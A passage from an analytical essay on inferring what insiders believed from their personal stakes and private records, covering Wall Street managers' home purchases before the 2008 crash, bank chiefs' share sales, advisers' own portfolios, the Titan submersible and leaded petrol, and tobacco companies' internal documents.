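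Both results depend heavily on the people with the most valuable homes. When the researchers gave every home the same starting value, the sell-side gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. The gap between firms shrank to 4.8 points and was only marginally significant. Neither calculation suggests that sellers were better than investors at protecting themselves, but the results don't justify concluding that sellers were more deluded.

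### Whether they spent as if the bonuses would last

Cheng and colleagues compared house prices with incomes using federal data on mortgage applications, which include the income the lender relied on. The data contain no names, so the researchers matched each purchase to an application by year, neighbourhood and loan size.

The homes the managers bought cost on average 3.2 times their annual income between 2000 and 2003, and 3.4 times between 2004 and 2006. Over the same periods, the analysts' ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.1 and the lawyers' from 2.9 to 3.3. If the managers had expected their bonuses to disappear, their ratio should have fallen compared with the others, and it did not.

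This is the weakest of the four tests. It covers only 73 managers and 45 analysts in the boom years, and incomes on mortgage applications often leave out share options and other pay. The margin of error is so wide that the managers could have cut their spending by about 0.7 of a year's income relative to the analysts without the test detecting it. That would show substantial caution in people buying homes at three times their income.

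Later sales of the homes are more informative. For every 100 managers who bought between 2004 and 2006, there were 22 sales of those homes from 2007 to 2009, compared with 10 per 100 analysts and 8 per 100 lawyers. Many managers had apparently bought homes they could not keep once the boom ended.

### Other reasons for buying

People buy houses for many reasons, and several of them could explain the managers' purchases without any belief that prices were safe.

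The managers might have bought houses because bonuses had suddenly made them richer. Comparing them with the analysts only partly controls for this, because the managers' incomes rose more. Between the early 2000s and the boom, the average income on the managers' mortgage applications rose by $92,000, or 37 per cent, while the analysts' rose by $58,000, or 16 per cent. In a comparison of 78 managers with 136 analysts at the same 19 firms, the managers bought significantly more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but the gap in 2004–2005 was only 0.025 and not significant. Larger raises may therefore explain some of the difference between the groups, but they don't explain why someone who expected a crash would put his raise into housing.

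More of the analysts than the managers lived around New York, where the boom was milder. Prices there rose by over 110 per cent from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by over 20 per cent, while in Los Angeles they rose by over 170 per cent and fell by over 40 per cent. If managers had recognised a bubble, they should have been most careful in Southern California, but Cheng and colleagues found that their purchases exceeded analysts' by more there. In 2004–2005, managers who owned homes around New York bought at a rate 0.055 higher than analysts there, compared with a gap of 0.218 in Southern California. However, the Californian comparison involves only 52 people, and the managers' lead over local lawyers was not significant in either place.

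The managers paid much the same interest rates as the analysts, and they do not seem to have shifted more of the risk to their lenders, since the typical loan in each group stayed at about 80 per cent of the purchase price. A worried homeowner can also refinance with a larger loan and keep the cash. The managers who refinanced in 2005 added somewhat more debt than the analysts who did so, but the difference was not significant. Such borrowing would have given a worried manager little protection, because lenders can often pursue a borrower's other assets to recover this kind of debt.

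In nonrecourse American states, a lender can usually take back the house but cannot pursue the borrower for the rest of the debt. A buyer there who puts down 20 per cent can lose little more than that. Someone who thought a crash was possible but not certain might well buy in such a state, keep any gains and default if prices collapsed. During the boom, the managers were not significantly more likely than the analysts to choose these states, after allowing for where they already owned homes.

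The managers' extra sales in 2007 and 2008 look more like a result of financial trouble than a late attempt to get out of the market. Managers who foresaw a further fall in prices should have sold whether or not they kept their jobs. Cheng and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to identify people who had lost or left a job. Among those people, managers sold homes at a rate of 0.187 a year and analysts at 0.071. Among the rest, the rates were similar, at 0.073 for managers and 0.061 for analysts. The numbers are again small, since these rates work out to about 17 sales by managers who had lost or left a job and about 6 by analysts who had.

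**Enjoyment.** The managers may have bought second homes to enjoy them, since a beach house is pleasant to own even if its price falls. In 2004–2005, however, their second homes were more likely than the analysts' to be condominiums, and were not significantly farther from home. The researchers suggest that the managers may have bought some of them to rent out, which would make them investments. Many buyers also resold quickly, so they did not enjoy their homes for long. Enjoyment could still have been a motive, since people can buy a holiday flat and then have to sell it when they lose their jobs.

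None of these checks is decisive, and several rely on a few dozen transactions. They are more convincing together because each explanation would have produced a different pattern in the data, and the researchers mostly didn't find those patterns. Bonuses are the exception and could still explain part of the managers' lead over the analysts.

### Would a doubter have stayed out of the market?

The method assumes that people who expect a crash buy fewer houses than people who don't. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called this premise "somewhat flimsy" and gave John Paulson as a counterexample. Paulson, the hedge fund manager who made a fortune betting against subprime mortgages, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and, according to Fortune, $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006.

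Paulson's purchase shows that a doubter may buy a house, but not that doubters buy as often as believers. He was far richer than the people in the study. If the Southampton house had lost a third of its value, he would have lost about $4 million, a trivial amount compared with his share of the $15 billion his funds made on the bet. The managers paid an average of about $830,000 for the homes they bought in 2005, and their average income on mortgage applications during the boom was about $340,000. The same percentage fall would have cost such a buyer most of a year's income.

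Informed but less wealthy people would be a useful comparison. In an April 2012 draft of the study, Cheng and colleagues included 81 real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not trade in it professionally. From 2004 to 2010, their home trading performed about 2.6 percentage points better than the managers' and 2.3 points better than other lawyers'. None of the real estate lawyers without a home bought one in 2004 or 2005, but about five would have if they had bought at the other lawyers' rates.

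This suggests that some people who knew about housing did hold back from buying, and that the method can detect it. But the group was very small and does not appear in the published article. Nobody asked these lawyers what they thought of house prices, so they may have held back for some other reason.

### Griffin's objections

Griffin, the economist who argues that banks knowingly misreported loans, gives several reasons to doubt that the managers' homes reveal what Wall Street knew.

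Griffin first objects that the sample was mostly lower-level and midlevel staff who worked on both mortgage and non-mortgage securities. He argues that most of them were not senior members of the groups that underwrote mortgage bonds, who would have seen the full extent of the fraud. He is largely mistaken about the non-mortgage staff, because Cheng and colleagues removed the people they could identify as working on other kinds of debt. He is right about seniority, so the study can't show what heads of mortgage departments, let alone chief executives, believed.

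He also suggests that the managers may have been riding the bubble, buying in the hope of selling before prices fell. Both this strategy and sincere optimism would produce heavy buying during the boom, so purchases alone cannot distinguish them. Sales are more informative, because someone riding the bubble has to sell near the top. The managers sold fewer homes than the analysts until 2007, and when their sales rose, the increase came mainly from people who had lost jobs.

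But a manager could have tried to ride the bubble and failed. One who planned to sell in 2008 and found no buyers would look exactly like one who had never doubted the market. Griffin thinks this is how banks were caught. The data make it very unlikely that the managers as a group rode the bubble successfully. It is also somewhat unlikely that they tried and failed, since a house takes months to sell and is a poor thing to own when planning a quick exit, but the data do not rule this out.

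Alternatively, the managers could have kept a large house but protected themselves elsewhere, by betting against housing through derivatives or selling their shares in mortgage companies. Cheng and colleagues saw only property and mortgages, so they cannot test this directly. They argue that hedging against a fall in house prices was difficult, because house-price derivatives barely traded and homebuilders' shares do not track the price of a particular house closely enough. A person who bets against a share also has to borrow it, and may run out of money if the price keeps rising before it falls.

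These are good reasons to think that few midlevel managers were hedged, but a person's house can still be a misleading guide to his overall exposure to housing. Dwight Schar, then chairman of the homebuilder NVR, spent $70 million on an oceanfront house in Florida in 2004 and sold $88.4 million of shares the following May, according to newspaper reports summarised by CNN Money (2005). A researcher who looked only at property records would have counted him as a strong believer in housing and missed the larger share sales.

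Finally, Griffin points out that a manager could have expected a crash but thought his own area would escape it. He notes that New York, where most of the underwriters were based, never had the wild price swings of states such as Nevada and Florida. The Californian results weaken this objection somewhat, because managers there bought even more eagerly in a market that was rising much faster. But they could also have thought their own towns would escape. The purchases are therefore better evidence of what each manager thought about prices where he was buying than of what he thought about the country as a whole.

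### What the averages can hide

Even if every manager's purchases perfectly reflected his beliefs, the study would describe only the average manager. Suppose one in ten foresaw the housing crash and bought nothing in 2005. If the rest bought at the rate the study found, the group would have made about 31 or 32 purchases instead of 35. Chance could easily move the total by six in either direction, so nobody would notice the difference.

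The study is good evidence against the idea that managers in the industry generally saw the crash coming, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular trader did, especially if investigators have that trader's emails. A regulator should therefore not treat it as a defence for any individual.

The study also provides little evidence of what the managers believed about subprime lending, because they were not subprime borrowers and did not live in the neighbourhoods where most subprime loans failed. A manager could have expected many poor borrowers to default and still expected his own house in Connecticut to hold its value. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They also accept that a perfectly rational person with the managers' information might have missed the bubble, in which case the managers would have been wrong without being biased.

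Some readers have drawn broader conclusions from the study. The title of Marginal Revolution's blog post about it, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014), ends with "not moral hazard". Moral hazard means taking risks because someone else will bear the losses. But the article states that bad incentives and mistaken beliefs can coexist and make each other worse. A lender with little reason to check borrowers has even less if he thinks house prices can never fall. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng makes a more limited claim: "There's little evidence that these bankers anticipated the broad crash in housing."

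### How stable the results are

The 2012 draft provides a rough check on the published results, because it used smaller samples of 207 managers, 161 analysts and about 425 lawyers outside real estate. In the draft, the managers bought significantly more than the lawyers in 2005, and their trading did not do significantly worse than either control group's. In the published article, the 2005 difference between managers and lawyers is not significant, but the managers' trading did significantly worse than the analysts'.

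Any single comparison deserves only limited weight. With 11 years of data, two control groups and several types of transaction, a few differences will be statistically significant by chance, and others will narrowly miss the threshold. The most important finding here, that the managers did not consistently sell earlier or buy less than the control groups, holds in both versions.

Other researchers can check the calculations using Cheng, Raina and Xiong's *Replication data for: Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), which has been available from a public archive since December 2019. Rerunning the analysis would catch calculation errors, but it could not fix problems with the sample or supply the missing information about people's wealth. That would require new data, perhaps on insiders in another housing boom.

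### What a repeat study would need

The most useful addition would be a group of known doubters. Cheng and colleagues could compare managers with people who had no special knowledge, but they had no measure of how often someone who expected a crash would buy a house anyway, which the likelihood ratio requires. A researcher could look for analysts who had published warnings about house prices, or fund managers of ordinary wealth who had bet against mortgages, and then find their homes in the same records. If the doubters bought nearly as often as everyone else, Fortune was right and we can learn very little from the managers' purchases.

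Researchers should draw the list of insiders from staff employed in 2002 or 2003, before the boom, so that it includes people who later left the industry. Someone who saw trouble in 2004 and left would not have registered for a securitization conference in 2006, so the list that Cheng and colleagues used may have omitted some of the people most likely to have known. The new list should also record what each person worked on and how senior they were, so that researchers could look separately at those who had seen the due diligence reports.

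The study would need more people, too. Suppose that ordinary homeowners make 0.07 purchases a year of the kind counted here, and that worried insiders make a quarter fewer, or 0.0525. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs roughly

7.84 × (0.07 + 0.0525) / 0.0175² ≈ 3,100 homeowner-years,

where 0.0175 is the difference between the two rates and 7.84 is a constant set by the chosen threshold and chance of success. Over a three-year boom, that means more than 1,000 homeowners in each group. Cheng and colleagues had about 300. Their sample was large enough to show that the managers were not buying much less than other people, because the managers in fact bought more. It would have been too small to detect mild caution.

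Researchers would also need more information about insiders' finances. Annual incomes would show whether insiders bought homes simply because their pay had risen, but the mortgage data gave incomes only for the years in which people bought. Records of shares, derivatives and other investments would show whether someone with two houses had also bet against housing. Most such records are private, so researchers might have to rely on volunteers, who would probably not include anyone with something to hide, or on investigators with the legal power to demand the records.

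Finally, before looking at the data, the researchers should publish which years, groups and transactions they will compare and what result would convince them that the insiders knew. A reasonable choice would be that insiders sold significantly more homes than the control groups in the two years before the peak, and that this was also true of insiders who had kept their jobs.

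## Examine other personal stakes: shares, advisers' portfolios and use of the product

Insiders who are wrong can lose more than their homes. Executives hold shares in the firms they run, financial advisers invest their own savings, and inventors sometimes try their inventions on themselves. Outsiders often take a large loss as proof of sincerity. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, its chief executive, Richard Fuld, held about 10.8 million of its shares, some of them through his family. The shares had been worth $931 million at their peak in February 2007 and were now worth almost nothing. Some commentators concluded that he must have failed to see the risks his bank was taking.

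Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what Fuld had taken out of Lehman before it failed. They did the same for James Cayne, who ran the investment bank Bear Stearns until two months before its emergency sale to JPMorgan in March 2008. The table gives their figures in millions of January 2009 dollars and leaves out salaries, which were small by comparison.

| | Fuld (Lehman) | Cayne (Bear Stearns) |
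|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 61.6 | 87.5 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 461.2 | 289.1 |
| Value of what was left after the collapse | 0 | 11.7 |
| **Total received** | **522.7** | **388.3** |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 300.8 | 360.3 |
| **Gain over the whole period** | **222.0** | **28.0** |

Fuld lost $931 million on paper but still had a net gain of $222 million. The $931 million was the value of his remaining shares at their peak price, and he had never invested that much.

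Cayne lost about $900 million on paper, and the case that he still came out ahead is weaker than it is for Fuld. Without his bonuses, Cayne lost money on Bear Stearns. He received $301 million from his shares, less than the $360 million they were worth at the start, even though the bank had given him more shares in the meantime.

### How to read a stake

A stake is evidence of what an insider believes only if losing it would hurt, which depends on what else the insider owns. A loss of $5 million would ruin most people, but not someone who has already sold $461 million of shares, because the proceeds are safe even if the firm collapses. Researchers can seldom measure properly how much a loss would hurt, because American executives have to report trades in their own company's shares but not the rest of their wealth.

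An insider's losses on shares are evidence of what he believed only if he was also free to sell them. Lehman and Bear Stearns made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. At least 4.6 million of Fuld's shares had vested by January 2008, meaning that he no longer had to earn them, and he sold none of those before the bankruptcy. He may not have been allowed to sell some of the others, and losses on any he could not sell reflect Lehman's pay rules.

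A worried executive might keep his shares even if he has the legal right to sell them. Investors may panic if a chief executive suddenly sells most of his shares, and he risks prosecution if he sells because of bad news that the public has not heard. Holding shares is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than it first appears.

Selling can be misleading too, because executives who receive much of their pay in shares will sell some regularly, if only to avoid having all their money in one company. Their sales are informative when they differ from their own usual pattern or from that of executives at other companies. Bear Stearns' top five executives made $318 million from selling shares and options in 2003 but only $46 million in 2006. If they had been selling because they expected a crash, we would expect the 2006 figure to be the higher one.

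Fuld's sales look more suspicious. They brought in $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006, up from $20 million to $57 million a year in the previous five years. But Lehman's share price had risen steeply, which probably explains part of the increase.

### Whether bank chiefs saw the crash coming

Lehman and Bear Stearns were only two banks, and commentators had picked them because their executives' losses were so large. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times his pay for that year. He could have sold most of them. His holding was worth more than 25 times his base salary, while companies that require executives to own shares typically ask for three to five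 times.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz then followed these executives' trades to the end of 2008. More than three-quarters reported no sales. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on his shares, including $28.8 million on shares he had kept. Many also lost heavily on their options. Executives can protect themselves without selling by making side deals that pay out if the share price falls. They have had to report such deals since 1996, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none in the records.

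The average loss overstates what a typical bank chief lost, because a few people held enormous stakes. Cayne, Fuld and three others owned about 35 per cent of the combined holdings of all 95. The median loss was $5.1 million, about twice the median annual pay of $2.5 million. That is still substantial, and most of these people could have avoided it by selling in early 2007.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse in the crisis. If chief executives had knowingly taken reckless risks, those with the least to lose should have taken the most. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that they believed in what they were doing.

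Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the collapse surprised Fuld, Cayne and their fellow executives, who would have sold more shares in 2007 if they had seen it coming. But they reject the further conclusion that pay could not have encouraged the risks. An executive who can cash in shares every year gains from anything that raises this year's price, even if it also raises the chance of disaster at some unknown later date. This incentive can influence him even if he doesn't expect a disaster, provided he cares less about one than he would if all his money were locked up in the bank. They add that their figures show only that the incentive existed, because an executive who saw no danger would have behaved the same way without it.

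The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what bank chiefs expected and the other is about what their pay rewarded. Both suggest that the chiefs did not expect their banks to fail.

Bhagat and Bolton's *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* studies the 14 largest American financial institutions from 2000 to 2008 and rejects the view that their losses came from unforeseen risk. According to The Baseline Scenario's *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?* (2011), the chief executives took out more than $2.6 billion and were still about $650 million ahead after their paper losses in 2008. Maclean's, in *Another CEO scandal*, reports that they were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, and suggests that confident executives would have held on or bought more. That ratio is weak evidence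 that they doubted their banks, because people who regularly receive shares as pay have little reason to buy more, so even a confident chief executive would sell far more often than he bought.

### What changed in 2006

A better test is whether executives at the most exposed banks began to sell more than executives elsewhere, and when. *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Cziraki, 2018) compares banks with high and low exposure to the housing market. Insiders at the two groups of banks traded similarly before 2006. From the middle of 2006, when American house prices first fell, insiders at the highly exposed banks were 20 per cent more likely to sell, and the difference was larger among chief executives. Insiders' trades in 2006 also helped to predict which banks' shares would do badly in the crisis, so they seem to have reflected real knowledge.

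Fahlenbrach and Stulz would have missed most of this, because they measured losses starting from what each chief executive still held at the end of 2006. Their figures do not include earlier sales.

An early draft, Cziraki's *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis* (2011), gives a sense of the amounts, though its figures differ somewhat from the published ones. In 2006, chief executives of the high-exposure banks sold an extra 9 per cent of their holdings, about triple their usual rate. The draft identified high-exposure banks by how badly their shares performed later, which is a weakness because a bank's shares can collapse for reasons that nobody inside it could have known. But it also tests several innocent explanations, such as executives selling because the price had risen, and finds that they do not account for the pattern.

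These executives sold an extra 9 per cent but kept most of their shares. Someone sure that his bank would fail would have sold as much as he could without attracting attention. The executives behaved more like people who had been confident until 2005 and then became somewhat less so. House prices were public, but bank insiders knew better than anyone else how much their own bank would lose if prices kept falling.

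Judging by these trades, a bank's reassuring public statement from 2005 was probably sincere. The same statement from late 2006 deserves more suspicion, especially if the person who made it had just sold an unusually large number of shares.

### The Bear Stearns fund managers

Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin managed two hedge funds at Bear Stearns that had borrowed heavily to invest in bonds backed largely by subprime mortgages. Both men had their own money in the funds. The funds collapsed in the summer of 2007, and their investors lost more than $1 billion. Federal prosecutors charged the two managers with fraud the following year.

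According to the indictment, Cioffi had about $6 million in the funds and moved $2 million of it elsewhere in March 2007 without telling investors. In April, Tannin wrote in a private email that the funds should perhaps close if a new analysis of their bonds was correct. Within days, the two men reassured investors on a conference call. Prosecutors also alleged that Tannin falsely told investors he was putting in more of his own money.

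A jury acquitted both men of all charges in November 2009. Defence lawyers had argued that the prosecution quoted the emails selectively, and that the managers were worried but still hoped to save the funds. Cioffi's stake fits that account reasonably well. He left about two-thirds of his money in, which would be strange if he knew the funds would fail, and he moved the $2 million into another Bear Stearns fund that he oversaw. But the withdrawal suggests he wasn't completely confident. He may have thought the funds would probably survive and wanted less money in them in case they didn't.

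The managers' stakes were also part of their sales pitch. Investors like to hear that a manager has his own money in the fund, so he has a reason to keep some there and mention it, whatever returns he expects. That makes the money he keeps in the fund weaker evidence that he is confident. A quiet withdrawal is stronger evidence of doubt, because he risks losing his investors' trust if they find out.

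### Advisers who bought what they recommended

Financial advisers offer a cleaner test than bank executives because they can trade their own investments without alarming other investors. Many advisers earn commission on the funds they sell, and critics suspect them of steering clients into expensive funds they would never buy themselves.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, using records from two large Canadian firms. The records covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013, and included the personal portfolios of most advisers.

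The advisers invested much as their clients did. Both groups overwhelmingly chose actively managed funds, in which a manager picks investments in the hope of beating the market, over cheaper funds that simply track it. Annual charges averaged 2.44 per cent on the advisers' own funds and 2.35 per cent on their clients'. After all fees, and after crediting advisers with the commission on their own purchases, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than a passive investment with similar risks.

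If the passive investment grew by 6 per cent a year, a shortfall of that size would reduce growth to 3 per cent. After ten years, C$100,000 would become about C$134,000 instead of C$179,000. The average adviser's own account held C$112,100, so at that rate his choices were costing him about C$3,400 a year.

An adviser might accept that cost if it helped him to sell. He could show clients his own portfolio as proof that he believed in the funds, and earn more from their commissions than he lost on his investments. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), in an earlier draft of the article, checked this using more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. Nearly 90 per cent kept a personal portfolio at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to impress, they continued to buy actively managed funds that were as expensive as before relative to others of the same type. They also still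 favoured funds that had recently done well, a habit that tends to cost investors money.

The draft also reports that the funds advisers bought for themselves alone were slightly more expensive and riskier. If advisers bought bad funds only for show, these funds should have been better. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly.

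This is some of the best evidence of sincere belief in the cases so far. The advisers were free to choose, clients could not see their portfolios unless the advisers showed them, and the behaviour continued after the reward had gone. An important gap is that the researchers saw only the accounts that advisers held at their own firm. An adviser could have kept most of his savings in cheap index funds elsewhere. That seems unlikely for the typical adviser, since those with larger portfolios at the firm invested more like their clients, but the data cannot rule it out.

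Previtero also received research funding from Canadian financial firms, including C$55,000 from five institutions that supplied data. Such firms would presumably rather hear that their advisers are mistaken than dishonest. But it is difficult to dismiss the transaction records because of this funding.

Sincere advisers can still work in a system that exploits clients. Some advisers in the data had been clients first and were already chasing recent winners then, so the job does not seem to have taught them to do it. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm might hire the sort of person who will recommend expensive funds in good faith. The conflict of interest would then lie with the firm, and an investigator who looked only at advisers would not find it.

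### When using the product is evidence

Some insiders risk their health or lives by using the product. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of the American company OceanGate, designed a submersible called Titan to take passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He was piloting it on 18 June 2023 when it imploded, killing him and the four others on board.

In its August report, the U.S. Coast Guard (2025) found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Titan had repeatedly gone down to about 3,800 metres with an acrylic window rated for 650. The investigators also described "intimidation tactics" and a toxic workplace culture at OceanGate, as Bahgat (2025) recounts in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*.

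Rush had a commercial reason to be on board, since tickets cost $250,000 and seeing the designer at the controls presumably reassured passengers. But ticket sales would not have been worth his life, so he almost certainly did not expect the submersible to fail.

He may still have thought it more dangerous than he admitted, because some people knowingly take risks for adventure, but his repeated dives make this less plausible. If he had put the chance of dying at 1 in 100 on each dive, he might have accepted that once. Over 20 dives, the chance would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), which very few people would accept. He probably believed the risk on each dive was much smaller than 1 in 100.

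Rush's dives are therefore strong evidence that he was not lying about whether Titan would survive, but they do not show that he had good reasons for his confidence. He had received warnings and dismissed them, which suggests a motivated belief, or wilful blindness if he suspected that the warnings were right and avoided checking. His passengers could reasonably infer from his presence that he trusted the vessel, but they would have learned more about its safety from the window's depth rating.

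Thomas Midgley also exposed himself to his own product, but in front of reporters and for a few minutes. Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, had helped to invent tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924, workers making it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) describes how, at a press conference on 30 October, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands, wiped them with a handkerchief, and held a bottle under his nose for more than a minute.

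He knew the additive was dangerous. About ten months earlier, he had told fellow chemists that dipping a finger in it caused insomnia and loss of appetite, and that larger amounts caused hallucinations. In January 1923 he had written that he had "a touch of lead poisoning", according to KION, and he had spent months recovering in Florida, according to BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*. He mentioned none of this to the reporters. Kovarik thinks he quite possibly poured harmless glycerine instead of the real additive.

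Midgley repeated the demonstration in his office in Dayton, Ohio, the following May. "I'm not taking any chance whatever," he told a reporter from the New York newspaper The World, adding that this would be true even if he did it every day. According to The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), he also said in the interview that the company fired any worker who spilled the additive on himself. A manager who really thought it safe to wash in the additive every day would not need that rule.

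Rush and Midgley both used their products in front of people they wanted to persuade, so the presence of an audience doesn't by itself show whether an insider believes in the product or is performing. Rush faced the same danger as his passengers for hours at a time, over many dives. Midgley chose a brief exposure that he had reason to think he would survive, to a liquid that nobody present could check, while his workers had breathed the fumes for whole shifts. An investigator should compare the insider's exposure with that of workers and customers, and find out what precautions the insider takes when reporters are not there.

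Midgley may nonetheless have sincerely believed that the diluted petrol sold to motorists was safe. It contained about one part of the additive in a thousand, and he told The World that some 300 million gallons had been sold without harming a single garage worker. Critics such as Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that people would develop chronic lead poisoning from breathing exhaust dust day after day. Midgley said exhaust posed no danger to the public, but admitted in the same interview that his company had never tested its effect in the streets. Even if the liquid he washed his hands with was genuine, the demonstration could not have shown that breathing exhaust dust for a long time was safe.

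## Compare private words with public ones: tobacco companies and dot-com analysts

Many cigarette executives smoked, but that is poor evidence that they thought smoking was safe. In *Ashes to Ashes*, Kluger describes how ambitious officials at Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, risked seeming disloyal if they did not at least pretend to smoke. Some executives were presumably also addicted. The industry's internal documents are much more revealing, and lawsuits have made millions of them public.

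This method compares a firm's dated private documents with its dated public statements about the same claim. A document counts against a statement only if it predates the statement. The investigator should find out who wrote the document, whether the person who made the statement had read it, and who selected it from all the others and why.

Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said in a 1971 television interview that cigarettes posed no danger to pregnant women or their babies. The company's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, had given him information in 1969 that contradicted this, according to the federal appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009). In 1977 a company lawyer also sent Cullman a "warning" that research sponsored by several cigarette companies had found that smoke causes emphysema, but it can't be used to judge the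 interview because it came six years later and concerned a different disease.

### What the companies claimed in 1954

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to public alarm about smoking and lung cancer. They hired a public relations firm and agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less dangerous than their competitors'. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers.

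The advertisement said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. It added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and promised money for research.

An executive could have thought that smoking probably caused cancer and still said honestly that nobody had proved it. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report in 1964. The sentence about belief, however, did not depend on a consensus, so a company that privately thought its cigarettes probably caused cancer could not honestly have published that sentence, even in 1954.

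In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco industry under a law meant mainly for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. Over the nine-month trial, 84 witnesses testified in person and 162 in writing, and there were almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler found that the companies had defrauded smokers by, among other things, denying that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. Some of the government's other allegations did not convince her, such as the claim that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes.

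### The two records side by side

The table matches private words with later or roughly simultaneous public ones from the same organisation. The Tobacco Institute was the industry's trade association.

| Organisation | In private | In public | Had the speaker seen the private evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | 1953: Claude Teague, a chemist, reviews 78 papers and concludes that clinical studies tend to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | January 1954: the company joins in the Frank Statement | Unclear |
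| R.J. Reynolds | 1962: Alan Rodgman, a chemist, calls the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | 1963: the company tells a schoolteacher that medical science has not established a direct causal link with any disease | Unclear |
| Brown & Williamson | 1963: the company's chief lawyer calls nicotine "an addictive drug" | 1994: the chief executive tells Congress he does not believe nicotine is addictive | Unclear, since a different man was speaking 31 years later |
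| Philip Morris | 1969: Wakeham informs Cullman about smoking and pregnancy | 1971: Cullman denies the danger on television | Yes |
| Tobacco Institute | After a 1981 study links secondhand smoke to lung cancer, industry consultants report that the institute knows the study is correct | The institute's advertisements and press releases say the study contains a statistical error | Yes, according to the consultants |

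The last two rows are the most damaging because the private information in each directly contradicts the public statement, and somebody connected it to the speaker. The first row is much weaker. Teague, a young chemist, described the animal experiments as inconclusive, and his literature review is hardly evidence of what the president of R.J. Reynolds thought.

### What the scientists believed

There is little doubt that by the late 1950s the industry's scientists believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 scientists from British American Tobacco, which owned Brown & Williamson, toured the United States and Canada and spoke to leading researchers. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed it. Some of those people worked outside the industry, so this was not a survey of company scientists alone. But the visitors were writing for their employer, which had nothing to gain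 from an exaggerated account of the danger.

In 1956 Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reported finding several compounds in the smoke of Camel cigarettes, some of them known or potential causes of cancer. He argued that the company needed a way to remove all or nearly all of them. A 1961 memorandum at another company, Liggett & Myers, listed cancer-causing materials among the contents of cigarette tobacco.

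A chemist gains nothing by telling his employer that its main product causes cancer, so he is far more likely to write this if he believes it than if he doesn't. These documents are therefore strong evidence of what the chemists believed.

William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he never talked with a scientist there who said smoking doesn't cause disease. He was testifying long afterwards against his old employer, but Kessler found him credible. He also said the company hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an implicit admission. But a company might want such a cigarette simply because its customers were worried.

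Public admissions can be self-serving too. Rothmans was trying to win customers in Canada when it announced that the link with cancer "has been established beyond all reasonable doubt". It stood to profit from frightening other companies' customers, because it was also claiming, as Time reported, that its own filter cigarettes gave 14.4 to 38.7 per cent less tar than the four best-selling Canadian filter brands.

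Later admissions are hard to interpret for other reasons. In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. Four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness. The major companies ran corrective statements in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Kessler had ordered them to, so the statements are not evidence of what anyone at the companies believed.

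### What the executives believed

Tobacco executives in 1954 quite plausibly believed what they told the public. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, said that many officials in 1953 thought the charges against cigarettes were unsubstantiated and expected research to refute them. Jacobs was not neutral, but his account would explain some of the executives' bolder promises. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, declared in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any knowledge that its product was harmful. A careful liar would probably have avoided that promise, because it could easily be quoted against him later.

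Twenty years later, it is much harder to accept that insiders sincerely held the same belief. Farone testified that when he discussed the evidence with Philip Morris executives, none of them challenged it, and they talked about how the company should respond. William Kloepfer, the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations, admitted to its president that their basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". That is an odd thing to write about a position one thinks is true, although he was describing an accusation that others might make, and a nervous publicist might say the same of an honest position.

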